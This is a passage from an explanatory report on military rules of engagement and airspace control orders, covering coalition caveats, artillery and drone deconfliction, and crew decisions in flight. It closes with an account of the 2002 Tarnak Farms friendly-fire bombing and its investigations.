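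He proposes that every soldier learn four standing rules under the acronym RAMP: return fire with aimed fire, anticipate attack, measure the amount of force, and protect with deadly force only human life and property that the commander has designated. Commanders would add to these for each mission, for example by listing signs of a coming attack. Three alert levels would govern whole units, and a standard annex would hold the more detailed rules.

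Soldiers would practise with scenarios, much as police cadets do. Martins drafted nine, closely based on real incidents, and recommended interactive video for rehearsing them. Commanders had already used similar short scenarios in Saudi Arabia in 1990 and in Somalia.

Martins expected four objections, including that soldiers trained in restraint will fight less effectively in war. He answers that disciplined fire also helps in conventional battles, because it saves ammunition and reduces accidental attacks on friendly troops. Another objection is that his system is complicated. He replies that the existing one is a collection of often inconsistent texts from hundreds of headquarters. Some coalition limits might not fit the four rules, but commanders could put those in the annex.

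The remaining objection is that land commanders also direct aircraft and request naval gunfire, so a separate method for land forces ignores how the services fight together. Martins answers that the services differ, for instance in the age and experience of the people who decide to fire. He concedes that the legislative model may work tolerably well for air and naval forces.

His two cases only partly support him. The sentries in Beirut had contradictory rules and the soldiers in Somalia had unclear ones, so better drafting would have helped both. Training people on contradictory orders may teach them one order and leave them unprepared for the other. The concession about air forces also needs a limit, because aircrews can study detailed rules before a flight but have no more time than a sentry to interpret them once a missile is on its way. They need clear ROE and rehearsals that use the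 current version.

### Asking for a change

Commanders who find their ROE unclear or inadequate should ask for a change immediately, according to Cole and colleagues. The Sanremo handbook uses three messages for this: a request, an authorisation (or refusal) and an implementation message. Each gives the reasons, the new rules, the rules cancelled, the rules still in force and any remarks. Because every message repeats the full list, a commander needs to keep only the latest one.

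Suppose that two weeks into the operation, small drones begin following relief aircraft as they come in to land. The drones are too close to the airfield for crews to wait for permission to fire.

| Message | From and to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Request, serial one | Air commander to joint force commander | Asks to let crews shoot down drones within three miles of a relief flight without calling headquarters, and to attack launch sites across the border. Reports three near-collisions and warns that relief flights will stop if nothing changes |
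| Authorisation, serial one | Joint force commander to air commander | Approves shooting down the drones. Refuses attacks across the border while ceasefire talks continue. Lists all other rules in force |
| Implementation, serial one | Air commander to flying units | Puts the new rule into effect from 0600 tomorrow. Adds that crews must first check the list of coalition drones. Repeats that they may not attack the launch sites |

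The implementation message repeats the refusal so that no squadron assumes the whole request was approved. In the Sanremo handbook's example, a naval commander is authorised to counter force used against the mission but may not enter a neighbour's territorial sea, because the United Nations Secretary-General is pursuing a diplomatic solution.

If the joint force commander lacked the authority to decide, the request would go to a higher authority. An American combatant commander would send it to the Secretary of Defense through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Each headquarters numbers its own messages, so a reply may have a different serial number from the request it answers and must cite that request.

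American ROE messages also explain the policy behind the rules. In one set of samples, US forces must stay neutral in a border conflict between two allies and keep fifty nautical miles from both coasts. When the fighting dies down, a new message lifts the distance limit and requires ships to watch a third country's forces, which may try to restart the fighting. The ships may use any means short of armed force. A captain who knows the purpose of the rules can respond sensibly to something the message does not cover, such as a collision.

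The old rule applies until the new one takes effect, even if it no longer suits the situation. The Department of Defense requires staffs to ensure that the whole force uses only the latest serial, and to keep a catalogue of requests and approvals. The start time in the implementation message also helps keep the force on the same rules, since some crews will be in the air when the message arrives. In 1994, two parts of the force in Operation Provide Comfort, over northern Iraq, were working from mismatched instructions, with fatal results.

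### Rules for a coalition

The Sanremo handbook assumes that each country will approve its own ROE and follow its own law and policy. It therefore includes alternative rules that contradict one another, and treats telling the coalition commander about differences as more important than agreeing on every rule. It recommends negotiating over differences instead of limiting the whole force to the few actions that every member permits.

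Some differences between allies come from treaties. Countries that have joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions may not use those weapons, but the United States has not joined, so allied aircraft may need different weapons to attack the same target. Allies may also disagree about whether they are in an armed conflict, or whether soldiers may use deadly force to protect property. Some countries treat unit self-defence as both a right and a duty, while others treat it only as a right, and some countries let higher authorities restrict it.

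A national caveat is a limit that one country places on what its forces may do within a coalition. Some caveats reflect law and others policy. Planners should find out which they face, because a government may be able to lift a policy limit quickly but cannot waive a treaty in the same way. Caveats apply to a country's uncrewed aircraft as well as to its crews.

Commanders can list the differences in a matrix, with rules down the side and countries across the top. In the handbook's example, four countries are stopping ships at sea. All four may defend one another's units, although one needs permission first. Three may fire warning shots, two of them without asking higher authority. Only one may board a ship whose crew refuses to cooperate, so the commander has to keep that country's ship within reach of likely suspects. An air commander could use a similar table to decide which fighters should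 patrol near a border.

The American division in Baghdad took a looser approach in 2005. Its ROE, quoted in Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, let coalition forces set stricter rules under their national caveats and left conflicts to be settled case by case. Settling conflicts this way can work for a raid planned over several days, but it doesn't help two allied pilots who discover when they are already over a target that only one of them may attack it.

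American forces under a multinational commander follow that force's ROE for the mission only if an order from the Secretary of Defense authorises it, and they keep the American right of self-defence. When they work beside allies but stay under US command, they try to agree common ROE. If that fails, they follow American ROE and tell their partners before the operation begins.

In an air operations centre, a national representative, known as the red card holder, often has the power to withhold that country's aircraft from a target. Suppose planners assign an ally's aircraft to attack a bridge. The ally's representative checks the target against national law and ROE, and may telephone the capital. If the representative refuses, the planners can give the bridge to another country's aircraft, change the attack to meet the objection, or drop it. The refusal binds only that country's forces and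 does not mean the attack would be unlawful for everyone.

This arrangement lets a government join a campaign without handing over responsibility for what its crews bomb, and some governments might not send aircraft otherwise. It also takes time, which matters when a target is moving, and it can leave the riskier or less popular missions to the countries with the fewest caveats. Planners can reduce the delay by asking representatives about types of target in advance. A pilot who sees something unexpected must still follow national rules, whatever the representative agreed to earlier.

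### The dispute over looser American rules

In early March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, publicly dismissed "stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch warned the same day that such talk can seem to belittle the legal limits that protect civilians and keep operations lawful, according to *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026), an article on a military news site. The article describes ROE as a formal system that connects decisions to use force with strategy, law and the control of escalation.

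Supporters of looser rules can cite the official commission on the Beirut bombing, which found that the ROE had "contributed to a mind-set that detracted from the readiness" of the marines. The Lieber Institute's argument that peacekeeping rules are unsuitable for a large war also supports reviewing the restrictions that commanders have accumulated. But the killing in Somalia shows the danger of leaving soldiers unsure when they may fire, and soldiers who hear a public remark that some rules are stupid still don't know which rules are meant.

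Hegseth approves the standing ROE, so he can already tell a commander to remove a restriction that serves no purpose, unless the law imposes it. The March 2026 article still treats the 2005 instruction as the basis of the American system, so crews should keep following the written rules until an order changes them.

The role of military lawyers is also in dispute. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the most senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks. Lawyers only advise and cannot block a rule, so the value of legal review depends on their willingness to object. If they keep quiet about an unlawful rule, crews may carry it out.

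If the United States loosened its ROE, allied aircraft would still operate under their own governments' rules, and coalition planners would have more targets that only American crews could attack.

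## Turning the rules into airspace orders

A crew in flight rarely has time to consult the law or the full rules of engagement (ROE), so it works mostly from the day's orders. In those orders, planners have already turned many legal, political and safety limits into routes, heights, times and codes. Five documents pass these limits from the joint force commander to the crew.

| Document | Who issues it | Timetable | Main contents | Changes |
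|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace control plan | Airspace control authority, with the joint force commander's approval | Before or at the start of an operation | Boundaries, controllers, how to request airspace, accepted risk, back-up procedures | New version as the operation develops |
| Air defence plan | Area air defence commander, with the joint force commander's approval | As above | Identification criteria, engagement zones, weapons control | New version; a weapons control status can change at any time |
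| Airspace control order (ACO) | Airspace control authority | Usually every 24 hours | Volumes, routes and lines, with their times | During the day, as needed or at set intervals |
| Air tasking order (ATO) | Air commander | Usually every 24 hours | Missions, aircraft, times, call signs, codes | The air operations centre retasks aircraft |
| Special instructions (SPINS) | Air commander | A standing set, plus instructions with the ATO | Identification, communications and self-defence details | Updates with later orders |

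NATO wants staffs to coordinate the two plans. If air defenders treat any aircraft outside a corridor as suspect, the corridor has to run where friendly crews can fly.

An American air operations centre normally plans each daily ATO over 72 to 96 hours, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Airspace as a Weapon*, a booklet for US Army commanders. On a Monday, the staff may be supervising Monday's missions, finishing Tuesday's order and choosing targets for Wednesday and Thursday. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) divides this cycle into six phases, from strategy to an assessment of the results.

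A unit that needs a block of air sends a request to the airspace control authority's staff, who compare it with other units' requests. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control* (2021), the centre's planning division usually resolves conflicts until the orders go out, and its operations division handles later changes.

### From a border to a block of air

Suppose the ROE forbid crews to enter a neutral coastal country. International law gives that country sovereignty over the air above its land and its territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. A pilot flying a patrol cannot work out where those waters end, so planners do it beforehand. They plot the limit, add a margin and publish the coordinates for each corner of a zone that is closed at all hours from the surface to 60,000 feet.

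The margin is a matter of judgement. A jet at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so a zone that began at the border would leave a crew no time to notice a mistake and turn. A ten-mile margin gives the crew about 75 seconds. A wider margin would be safer, but it would lengthen routes and give enemy aircraft more room to hide.

Planners treat civil traffic similarly. They keep an airway open by publishing its width and heights, and route military aircraft above, below or around it. In a sample table of acceptable risks, NATO allows no risk to civil aviation from any military system in any circumstances. Planners may have little say over the airway itself. In the U.S. Air Force's view, the host country keeps control of its own airspace, so visiting forces mainly use its published procedures, though the host may defer to the joint force commander in a major war.

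An airspace zone's coordinates and times don't explain why it is closed. It might protect a border, a parachute drop or a tanker refuelling other aircraft. Most crews can stay out without knowing the reason, but a crew with an engine on fire might have to enter and needs to know what it would meet there. Planners can help by stating each zone's purpose in the order.

An airspace volume also does not determine whether a crew may attack a target inside it. A kill box, for example, is a marked-out block in which aircraft can attack ground targets with less coordination with other forces, so crews can skip some radio calls. Under NATO's definition, those attacks must still comply with the law of armed conflict and the ROE.

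### Radar control and published separation

Controllers keep aircraft apart in two ways. Under positive control, a controller tracks each aircraft electronically, knows what it is and can communicate with it throughout. Under procedural control, crews and gunners stay apart by keeping to published routes, heights and times, even if no controller is tracking them.

Positive control carries less risk and uses airspace more efficiently, but it needs radars, data links and trained people, and an enemy can jam or hack the equipment. Procedural control is harder to disrupt but can waste space, since a zone may stay closed when nobody is using it. NATO therefore expects published measures to be ready as a back-up wherever controllers rely on radar. Some objects, such as shells and cruise missiles, need these measures from the start, because controllers cannot give instructions to a shell in flight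 and cruise missiles are so small and fast that friendly radars have trouble tracking them.

Several kinds of zone divide the air between users and weapons:

- A restricted operating zone limits what one or more kinds of user may do there, for example around a refuelling track or an artillery battery.
- A missile engagement zone is normally for surface-to-air missiles.
- A fighter engagement zone normally leaves air threats to fighters.
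- A joint engagement zone lets fighters and missiles engage at the same time, so the missile crews need a reliable picture of which aircraft are friendly.
- At sea, a crossover zone lies beyond the missile engagement zone. Fighters in close pursuit may enter it, but must count down the seconds to their shot over the radio.

The coordinating altitude separates one controller's airspace from another's. For example, an army division might control the air up to 15,000 feet and an airborne controller the air above. The coordination level, despite its similar name, is the height below which fixed-wing aircraft normally do not fly, which leaves the lowest air to helicopters and drones. The U.S. Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude*, an advisory of August 2025, tells all users to coordinate before they fly or fire through either one. The airspace control plan specifies whether the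 coordination level is mandatory or only recommended.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

A weapons control status sets how freely air defenders may engage targets. Under weapons free, they may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

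The law and the ROE still apply under weapons free, so a missile crew needs good grounds for treating its target as military. Taken literally, the order would let the crew shoot down an airliner, because an airliner is not a friendly military aircraft. Commanders can reduce this danger by using weapons free only where no civil or friendly aircraft should be. NATO provides for weapons free zones around important sites other than airbases, and advises planners to keep friendly transit routes out of them.

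The status can vary by place and by weapon, and it can change quickly. An air defence commander might keep every missile battery at weapons tight, then order one to weapons hold for ten minutes while a damaged bomber with no working transponder flies home through the battery's zone. The U.S. Air Force treats self-defence as part of every weapons control procedure. The SPINS normally state whether self-defence extends to defending others, so a battery commander should check them before an allied aircraft comes under attack nearby.

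### Twenty minutes of artillery

In an invented example, an army division wants its howitzers to shell enemy guns 20 kilometres away from 1400 to 1420. The shells climb to 20,000 feet and take about 70 seconds to land. Four strike jets are due to cross the line of fire at 1410, at 22,000 feet, on their way to bomb a bridge.

In NATO's sample table, shells must stay at least two kilometres from fixed-wing aircraft and one kilometre from helicopters. Adding a two-kilometre margin around the shells' path gives a block 24 kilometres long, 4 kilometres wide and about 27,000 feet high. The jets would pass 2,000 feet, or about 600 metres, above the highest shells, so the two plans conflict. At 480 knots, though, each jet would spend only about 16 seconds inside the block.

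| Option | Cost | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| The jets climb to 28,000 feet | Fuel, and perhaps more exposure to enemy radar; heavily loaded jets may not manage it | Air operations centre, after checking with the flight lead |
| The jets pass behind the howitzers | About 15 seconds if they turn early, but the route enters a friendly missile engagement zone | Air operations centre and air defence commander |
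| The jets wait until after 1420 | At least ten minutes' fuel, and a late attack on the bridge | Air operations centre, for the air commander |
| The howitzers pause for five minutes | A quarter of the shelling, unless they continue for longer | Division commander |
| The jets cross while the howitzers fire | A shell could hit a jet | Ground commander; in NATO's specimen table, only for urgent fire to support troops in contact |

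If someone notices the conflict the day before, the airspace control authority's staff can propose any of these. They cannot order the howitzers to stop, so a dispute would go to the joint force commander.

If the division asks at 1340 on the day, there is no time for that. The division may have a joint air-ground integration center, which puts army staff in the same room as Air Force controllers who act for the air commander and the airspace control authority. Suppose the center controls the airspace up to a coordinating altitude of 15,000 feet. The shells will pass through that altitude, so the center has to agree on the timing with whoever controls the airspace above.

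A pause is probably the best choice, because the jets need little time to cross. The howitzers fire their last shell at 1407, and it lands just after 1408. The jets cross between 1410 and 1411, and the howitzers start again at 1412. If the division needs its full twenty minutes of shelling, the shelling can continue until 1425.

The staff could publish one closure from 1400 to 1425, with a note letting the strike flight through. Two closures would be clearer:

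- **First closure:** restricted operating zone for artillery, 24 by 4 kilometres, surface to 27,000 feet, 1400 to 1409.
- **Second closure:** the same block, 1412 to 1425.

Other crews then have two closures to avoid and no exception to interpret. The strike flight needs a separate instruction to cross between 1410 and 1411, once the controller confirms that the howitzers have stopped. The instruction should also tell the jets to climb above the block or hold short of it if they are late or hear no confirmation. Without that instruction, jets running five minutes late would reach the block at 1415, while shells are in the air.

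### Who can change an entry

An airspace control order contains measures that different commanders control. In the American system, the airspace control authority approves the airspace measures. The ground commander approves the lines that coordinate artillery and troop movements, then submits them for inclusion in the order, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned. The authority therefore publishes some lines that it cannot move on its own, and a pilot who objects to one may need an answer from the army.

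Army commanders do not own the airspace above their troops, according to the US Army handbook *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Management and Control* (Braszko and Marvel, 2025). A division that wants to control a volume of airspace must request it, show a tactical need and prove that its headquarters can control it.

How widely the airspace control authority should delegate is debatable. The Center for Army Lessons Learned wants Air Force controllers to stay at division headquarters, where they know the ground plan and can pass on changes without delay. The center is arguing the army's case, and others now question the arrangement. NATO is more cautious about dividing airspace and allows separate sub-area authorities only in very special cases, so that the whole force works to one plan. The artillery example partly supports both positions, because the division can clear its own low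 airspace quickly but its shells soon enter airspace that someone else controls.

American doctrine has also changed its definition of airspace control. The 2021 edition of the U.S. Air Force's airspace doctrine defined it as capabilities and procedures that promote safe, efficient and flexible use of the air. The service's 2025 advisory gives the current joint definition, which begins with "the exercise of delegated authority" over airspace and its users. The new wording makes it more important to know who delegated which authority. A January 2026 video, *AFDP 3-52 Highlights* (Self, 2026), presents a newer edition of the Air Force doctrine.

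### Late changes and long orders

NATO wants the airspace control order (ACO) to go out well before it takes effect, so that staff can extract what each crew needs. During a ground offensive, changes may come too often to allow that much notice. When a controller rearranges airspace before the change is published, the written order is wrong until publication, and only crews on the right radio frequency know about the change.

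Aircraft that stay up for a long time, such as large drones, may take off under one day's ATO and land under the next, so their operators have to load the new airspace during the flight. If the operators change shifts at the same time, the outgoing crew should tell the incoming one which order the aircraft is using.

The orders can also contain far more than any one crew needs. NATO's summary tables list nearly eighty kinds of measure, and a busy ACO may contain many entries of the same kind, so squadron staff pick out the relevant entries. Army battalions and smaller units usually see only excerpts, partly because the full orders are often classified, as Braszko and Marvel explain. Excerpts are easier to use, but whoever prepares them may leave out a line that matters.

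On some missions, crews turn off their identification transponders at one published line on the way to the target and turn them on again at another on the way home. A crew that misses the second line may be in danger because it returns to its own air defences without answering their electronic queries. Staff can reduce such mistakes by listing every measure near the planned route and the diversion airfields, instead of reading through the order and choosing what looks relevant.

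### Drones too numerous to list

Separate requests become impractical with hundreds of small drones, and Braszko and Marvel expect each American manoeuvre brigade to have that many soon. US joint doctrine, as quoted in the U.S. Air Force advisory, typically leaves smaller drones off the air tasking order (ATO) unless their altitude could bring them into conflict with other aircraft.

Braszko and Marvel suggest a standing zone for each battalion, open 24 hours a day. It would start about three kilometres behind the front line, extend three kilometres beyond the battalion's objective, and reach a height of 300 feet. Most short-range drones could fly there without individual requests. Medium-range drones would stay below 1,000 feet and coordinate with the brigade's airspace staff. Long-range drones typically fly at 2,000 to 4,000 feet, and the handbook recommends at least 30 minutes' notice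 for them.

Under this simple rule, other pilots know where drones may be, but not how many are flying or exactly where. The handbook therefore tells operators of short-range drones to land them immediately if they see a helicopter. A drone descending from 300 feet at three metres a second takes about 30 seconds to land, and a helicopter at 120 knots covers nearly two kilometres in that time. To land the drone in time, the operator would have to spot the helicopter when it is at least that far from the drone, which may be hard at night or among trees. A warning from the brigade about planned helicopter routes would help more than the operator's eyesight.

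France recorded a similar worry about NATO's 2024 doctrine, which suggests putting smaller drones on the low-level routes meant for slow aircraft such as helicopters. France warned of a risk to helicopter formations and asked that each user of a route know about the others on it.

Planners have to keep airspace clear for the path a drone will follow if it loses its control link, as well as for its planned mission route. Depending on its programming, the drone may circle while it tries to reconnect, fly to another airfield or return home. If jamming cuts the links to twenty drones at once, and all are programmed to return to the same airfield at the same height, they could collide.

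The American services have not settled who decides when these users conflict. In its August 2025 advisory, the U.S. Air Force lists as an open question who has the authority to prevent friendly fire between crewed aircraft, drones, artillery and loitering munitions, which are weapons that circle before they attack. The Air Force also asks whether a loitering munition counts as an aircraft or as artillery. Air controllers would presumably expect to direct it if it is an aircraft, but the ground commander's fire staff have a stronger claim if it is artillery.

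The services also disagree about vocabulary. The Air Force objects to calling the low air above troops the "air littoral", because the term has no definition in joint doctrine and could obscure the separate authorities of air and land commanders. The army handbook, published three weeks after the advisory, has a foreword about dominating the "air ground littoral". Under the handbook, the airspace control authority still allocates airspace, so the services disagree less than their terms suggest.

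Until the services settle the question, local commanders can decide the order of priority in advance. NATO allows a commander to accept a higher risk of shells hitting drones than crewed aircraft. A brigade could use the same principle to make drones give way to helicopters, with a named officer deciding exceptions, such as a drone guiding fire for troops under attack.

### Orders that software can read

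Airspace orders are already partly machine-readable. NATO sends them as formatted messages, and its form for requesting an airspace measure has separate fields for shape, height, time and controlling authority. A computer can compare those fields with an aircraft's route and find where the route and the measure overlap. The form also includes a reference number for Link 16, a military data link, so that staff can send urgent new measures to aircraft during the day.

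In the US Army, brigade staff can enter approved drone zones in the Tactical Airspace Integration System, which makes them visible to other users. Braszko and Marvel recommend using it with the artillery's software to show drone routes alongside other flights and the paths of shells. They warn that many drone operators may have no direct access to such tools, so brigade staff still have to pass this information on. In August 2025, MacDill Air Force Base in Florida became the first site to use a collaborative scheme for integrating low-altitude drones, according to *MacDill shaping the future of airspace* (Ly, 2025).

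Formatted fields can still be ambiguous. NATO's form allows height above ground, height above sea level and flight level, which is based on a standard air pressure. A ceiling of 300 feet above ground is 1,300 feet above sea level over a 1,000-foot hill. When air pressure is low, an aircraft may be more than 500 feet lower than its flight level indicates. Software has to convert all of these to a common reference before it can check whether two volumes overlap. Abbreviations can also be ambiguous. NATO uses ACP for both the airspace control plan and an air control point, which is a reference position for navigation.

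The form requires an identifier for each measure, but the time period and controlling authority may be left blank if the operation doesn't need them. A person who receives a zone with no end time can telephone to ask, but software needs a rule for that case. The safest rule is to treat the zone as active until someone confirms otherwise. NATO also warns that differences between its request form and the American version may cause problems when the two systems exchange messages.

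Free text is the hardest part for software. The form has a space for transit instructions, where staff might write "closed except to the strike flight, when the guns have stopped". To apply that, a program needs data on which aircraft belong to the strike flight and who can confirm that the guns have stopped. Publishing two closures, as in the artillery example, replaces most of the instruction with times that a program can check, but someone in contact with the guns still has to confirm that they have stopped.

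## What a crew does when rules conflict in flight

Published orders settle most questions before take-off, but a crew may still meet a situation nobody planned for and need several radio calls to reach the officer who could decide it. Maxims about which rule prevails are little help to a pilot who has neither the texts nor the time to compare them. The crew can instead take a few steps in order, starting with those it can reverse.

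### The steps open to a crew

Suppose the two fighters in the opening case are forty miles from the unidentified aircraft. If both sides fly straight at each other at 480 knots each, they will meet in two and a half minutes.

| Step | Who decides | Who can stop an attack at this point | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move out of danger | Flight lead, or any pilot in an emergency | Nobody has started one | Less time for every later step |
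| Hold fire | Any crew member | Anyone involved | A real attacker may fire first |
| Identify | Flight lead, by the method the ROE require | Flight lead or controller | Fuel, and more exposure if the fighters go closer to look |
| Ask the controller | Any pilot on the frequency | Controller, who can pass on a permission but cannot create one | Usually seconds |
| Wait for the air operations centre | Air commander, or an officer with delegated authority | That officer or a superior | Minutes, in which the target may escape |
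| Act in self-defence | Flight lead, or the pilot under attack | Flight lead may restrain a wingman; controller can report that the contact is friendly | Possibly the aircraft and its crew |
| Refuse an unlawful order | Every member of the crew | Whoever refuses | An unlawful attack goes ahead |

When rules conflict in flight, a crew first maneuvers to gain time. If a patrol turns away from an unidentified aircraft and matches its speed, the gap stops closing, and the crew can keep asking questions for as long as its fuel lasts. The patrol may have to stay, though, if a relief flight is behind it. The crew's next option is to hold fire, which seldom breaks any rule and which anyone taking part can call for, although only a few people can give permission to fire.

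If a controller answers "stand by", the request is still undecided and the crew does not yet have permission. A crew that already has a missile coming at it can go straight to evading it and firing back. The order of the steps matters most when nobody is sure there is a threat.

### Self-defence as an override

A crew may fire in self-defence even when the ROE for its mission forbid it or a controller has refused permission. Under the US standing rules, the force must be proportionate and necessary, meaning that someone has committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. Proportionate force may exceed the attacker's, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what a decisive response requires. If time and circumstances permit, the crew should warn the attacker and give it a chance to stop.

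It is hard to judge whether force is necessary when the crew could leave. A jet passing three miles above a gun can usually fly away, while troops guarding an airfield have to stay. If leaving would end the danger, it is hard to see why the crew would need to drop a bomb.

Corn blames the wording of the standing rules for a common misunderstanding of this right. The rules borrow the phrase "inherent right" from the United Nations Charter's article on self-defence by States, so many service members believe they have a personal right of self-preservation that no commander can restrain. Corn argues that they use force as agents of the State, within whatever authority the State gives them.

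Corn discusses the case of Michael Behenna, an American lieutenant in Iraq who drove a detainee to a remote spot, interrogated him at gunpoint without authority and shot him dead. Behenna testified that the detainee had thrown a lump of concrete and lunged for the pistol. A court-martial sentenced him to 25 years, later reduced to 20. The highest US military court held that he had lost any right of self-defence by unlawfully threatening the man with deadly force. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that nobody in a combat zone should automatically forfeit self-defence because their conduct was unauthorised.

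A pilot who flies low against instructions and draws fire has created some of the danger but has not assaulted the gunners, so the pilot would not lose the right to self-defense as Behenna did. The pilot would still have to explain why force was necessary.

### Orders a crew must refuse

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, holds people responsible for crimes they commit under orders unless they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the excuse applies mainly to war crimes.

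The United States has not joined the Court, but its *Manual for Courts-Martial* contains a similar test. Acting under orders is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Under the manual, courts may also infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and subordinates disobey at their own peril. That inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

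These tests work for an order to machine-gun shipwrecked sailors, but they rarely help a crew told to bomb a building that the controller describes as an enemy headquarters. That order is lawful if the description is true, which the crew cannot tell from the order's wording. The law also gives subordinates a reason to obey in doubtful cases, because someone who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful may face trial, while someone who obeys an unlawful order that looked lawful has a defence.

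A crew in doubt can usually ask another question or circle again instead of refusing outright. "Cleared to engage" is normally a permission, so a crew that decides not to fire has not disobeyed an order. The duty to take feasible precautions is a better guide than whether an order is manifestly unlawful, because the duty applies long before an order reaches that point.

### Tarnak Farms, 2002

On the night of 17 April 2002, Canadian soldiers were practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farms, a former al-Qaeda training camp south of Kandahar, Afghanistan, that coalition troops used as a firing range. They had booked the range through the American task force they served with. A sentry in the Kandahar control tower could halt their firing whenever aircraft came in to land.

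Major William Umbach and his wingman, Major Harry Schmidt, were flying two American F-16s to a tanker after a long patrol. At about 21:21 Greenwich time, nearly two in the morning in Kandahar, the pilots saw flashes and took them for anti-aircraft fire. Umbach got permission from the controllers in an AWACS radar aircraft to pinpoint the source. The Canadian Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Chronology of Events* (2002) times the next events to the second.

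| Greenwich time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:23:34 | Schmidt asks to fire his 20 mm cannon at the target |
| 21:23:42 | The controller tells the pilots to stand by and passes the request to the air operations centre |
| 21:23:45 | Umbach reminds Schmidt to make sure the target is not friendly |
| 21:25:00 | The controller tells them to hold fire and asks for more details |
| 21:25:04 | Schmidt reports men on a road and artillery firing at the jets, and declares self-defence |
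| 21:25:14 | The controller acknowledges |
| 21:25:17 | Umbach reminds Schmidt to check his weapon settings |
| 21:25:39 | Schmidt releases a 500-pound laser-guided bomb |
| 21:26:01 | The bomb hits, killing four Canadians and injuring eight |
| 21:26:11 | The controller tells the pilots to disengage because there are friendly troops at Kandahar |

Air Force Magazine's news roundup *“Friendly Fire” Pilot Loses Appeal* (2004) gives different times in its summary of the report by US Central Command (CENTCOM). In that summary, Schmidt released the bomb about five seconds after declaring self-defence, and the warning about friendly troops came 38 seconds after the declaration. The corresponding Canadian times are 35 and 67 seconds. The Canadian version is probably the better guide because it is more detailed and has two radio calls between the declaration and the release.

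The bomb took 22 seconds to fall, so in either version the warning came about ten seconds too late. Other people could have done little in five seconds, but in 35 seconds the controller could have repeated "hold fire" and Umbach could have ordered his wingman to stop. Umbach had the clearest authority to do so, but he used the time to help with the weapon settings. There was still a little time after release, because in another timeline from the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry, Schmidt switched on the guiding laser only seven seconds before impact.

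According to Air Force Magazine, the chief of the air operations centre "immediately" told the controller to deny the request. But the pilots did not hear "hold fire" until 86 seconds after Schmidt's request, and by then both jets had their lasers on the soldiers.

#### What the investigators found

Investigators from the coalition, led jointly by an American and a Canadian general, blamed the pilots' lack of flight discipline, which they concluded led to a violation of the ROE and an inappropriate use of lethal force (Kozaryn, 2002, *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*). Failings in the pilots' immediate chain of command contributed to the deaths but did not cause them.

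The separate Canadian inquiry also put the main fault on the pilots. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Executive Summary* (2002) accepted that a pilot might reasonably have mistaken the exercise for enemy fire, but the board thought a longer look from a safe height would have corrected the mistake. The soldiers were firing small arms and shoulder-fired anti-tank weapons, which could not reach the jets at the height they had been flying.

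Schmidt's manoeuvres counted heavily against him. The F-16s had been at about 20,000 feet, and after the release his jet was only 10,550 feet above the ground. CENTCOM's investigators concluded from many interviews that other F-16 pilots would have climbed and left. Under the heading of proportionality, they also noted that Schmidt had first asked to use a smaller weapon and had tried no non-lethal defence, such as flying away. His failure to try a non-lethal defence is a matter of necessity, and it is the more damaging point because he could have ended the danger without a bomb even if the guns had been hostile.

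The pilots had also broken their commander's published directions on reacting to anti-aircraft fire and on dropping weapons outside engagement zones. Under the US rules, a local instruction cannot take away a unit's right to self-defence, so these directions could not have forbidden Schmidt to fire back at a gun he could not otherwise escape. But they could prescribe how to escape, and he had not tried the method they set out.

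Both investigations found earlier failures. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry's *Detailed Findings* (2002) criticise the pilots' squadron for filtering airspace information out of its mission planning. Neither the F-16 pilots nor the AWACS crew knew the range existed. Schmidt also failed to mark the target properly, so he could not send its coordinates. With them, the air operations centre might have been able to match the flashes to the exercise.

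#### The defence and the penalties

Schmidt's lawyer, Charles Gittins, argued that his client had seen gunfire in an area known for Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters and that nobody had warned Schmidt of the exercise. He also said the AWACS crew had never given a direct order not to fire, according to The Washington Times (2004). Three Air Force combat pilots who reviewed the case wrote that Schmidt had acted reasonably.

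Testimony at a preliminary hearing in January 2003 gave the defence some support. The officer who relayed instructions to the pilots said he had never heard of Tarnak Farms. An intelligence officer testified that the pilots had been warned that friendly troops might be on the ground, but admitted he had not known of the Canadian exercise. But a senior officer from the air operations centre said the orders pilots had to read mentioned occasional live firing by coalition troops, and that Kandahar was well known as a friendly location.

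This evidence does more to explain why Schmidt misread the flashes than why he attacked. He didn't need to know about the range to climb away or to obey an instruction to hold fire. The claim that there was no direct order is hard to reconcile with the Canadian chronology, though Schmidt had only four seconds to take in "hold fire" before he declared self-defence.

The Air Force charged both men with four counts of involuntary manslaughter and eight of assault. It also moved disciplinary authority to a general who had not commanded the air campaign, to avoid an apparent conflict of interest, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Disciplinary authority for friendly fire incident changed* (2002). The hearing officer recommended against a court-martial. In June 2003 that general, Bruce Carlson, reprimanded Umbach for leadership failures and supported his request to retire.

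Carlson offered Schmidt a non-judicial hearing. The U.S. Air Force's *AF won’t court-martial F-16 pilots* lists the allegations that Schmidt had failed to make sure the target was not friendly, to follow his flight leader's direction to do so, and to stand by as the controller had told him. Schmidt demanded a court-martial, where a conviction could have brought 64 years in prison, but changed his mind a year later. In July 2004 Carlson found him guilty of dereliction of duty, fined him the maximum of $5,672 and wrote that he had "flagrantly disregarded a direct order". Schmidt lost his appeal that August. He stayed in the Air National Guard but could no longer fly Air Force aircraft.

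### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

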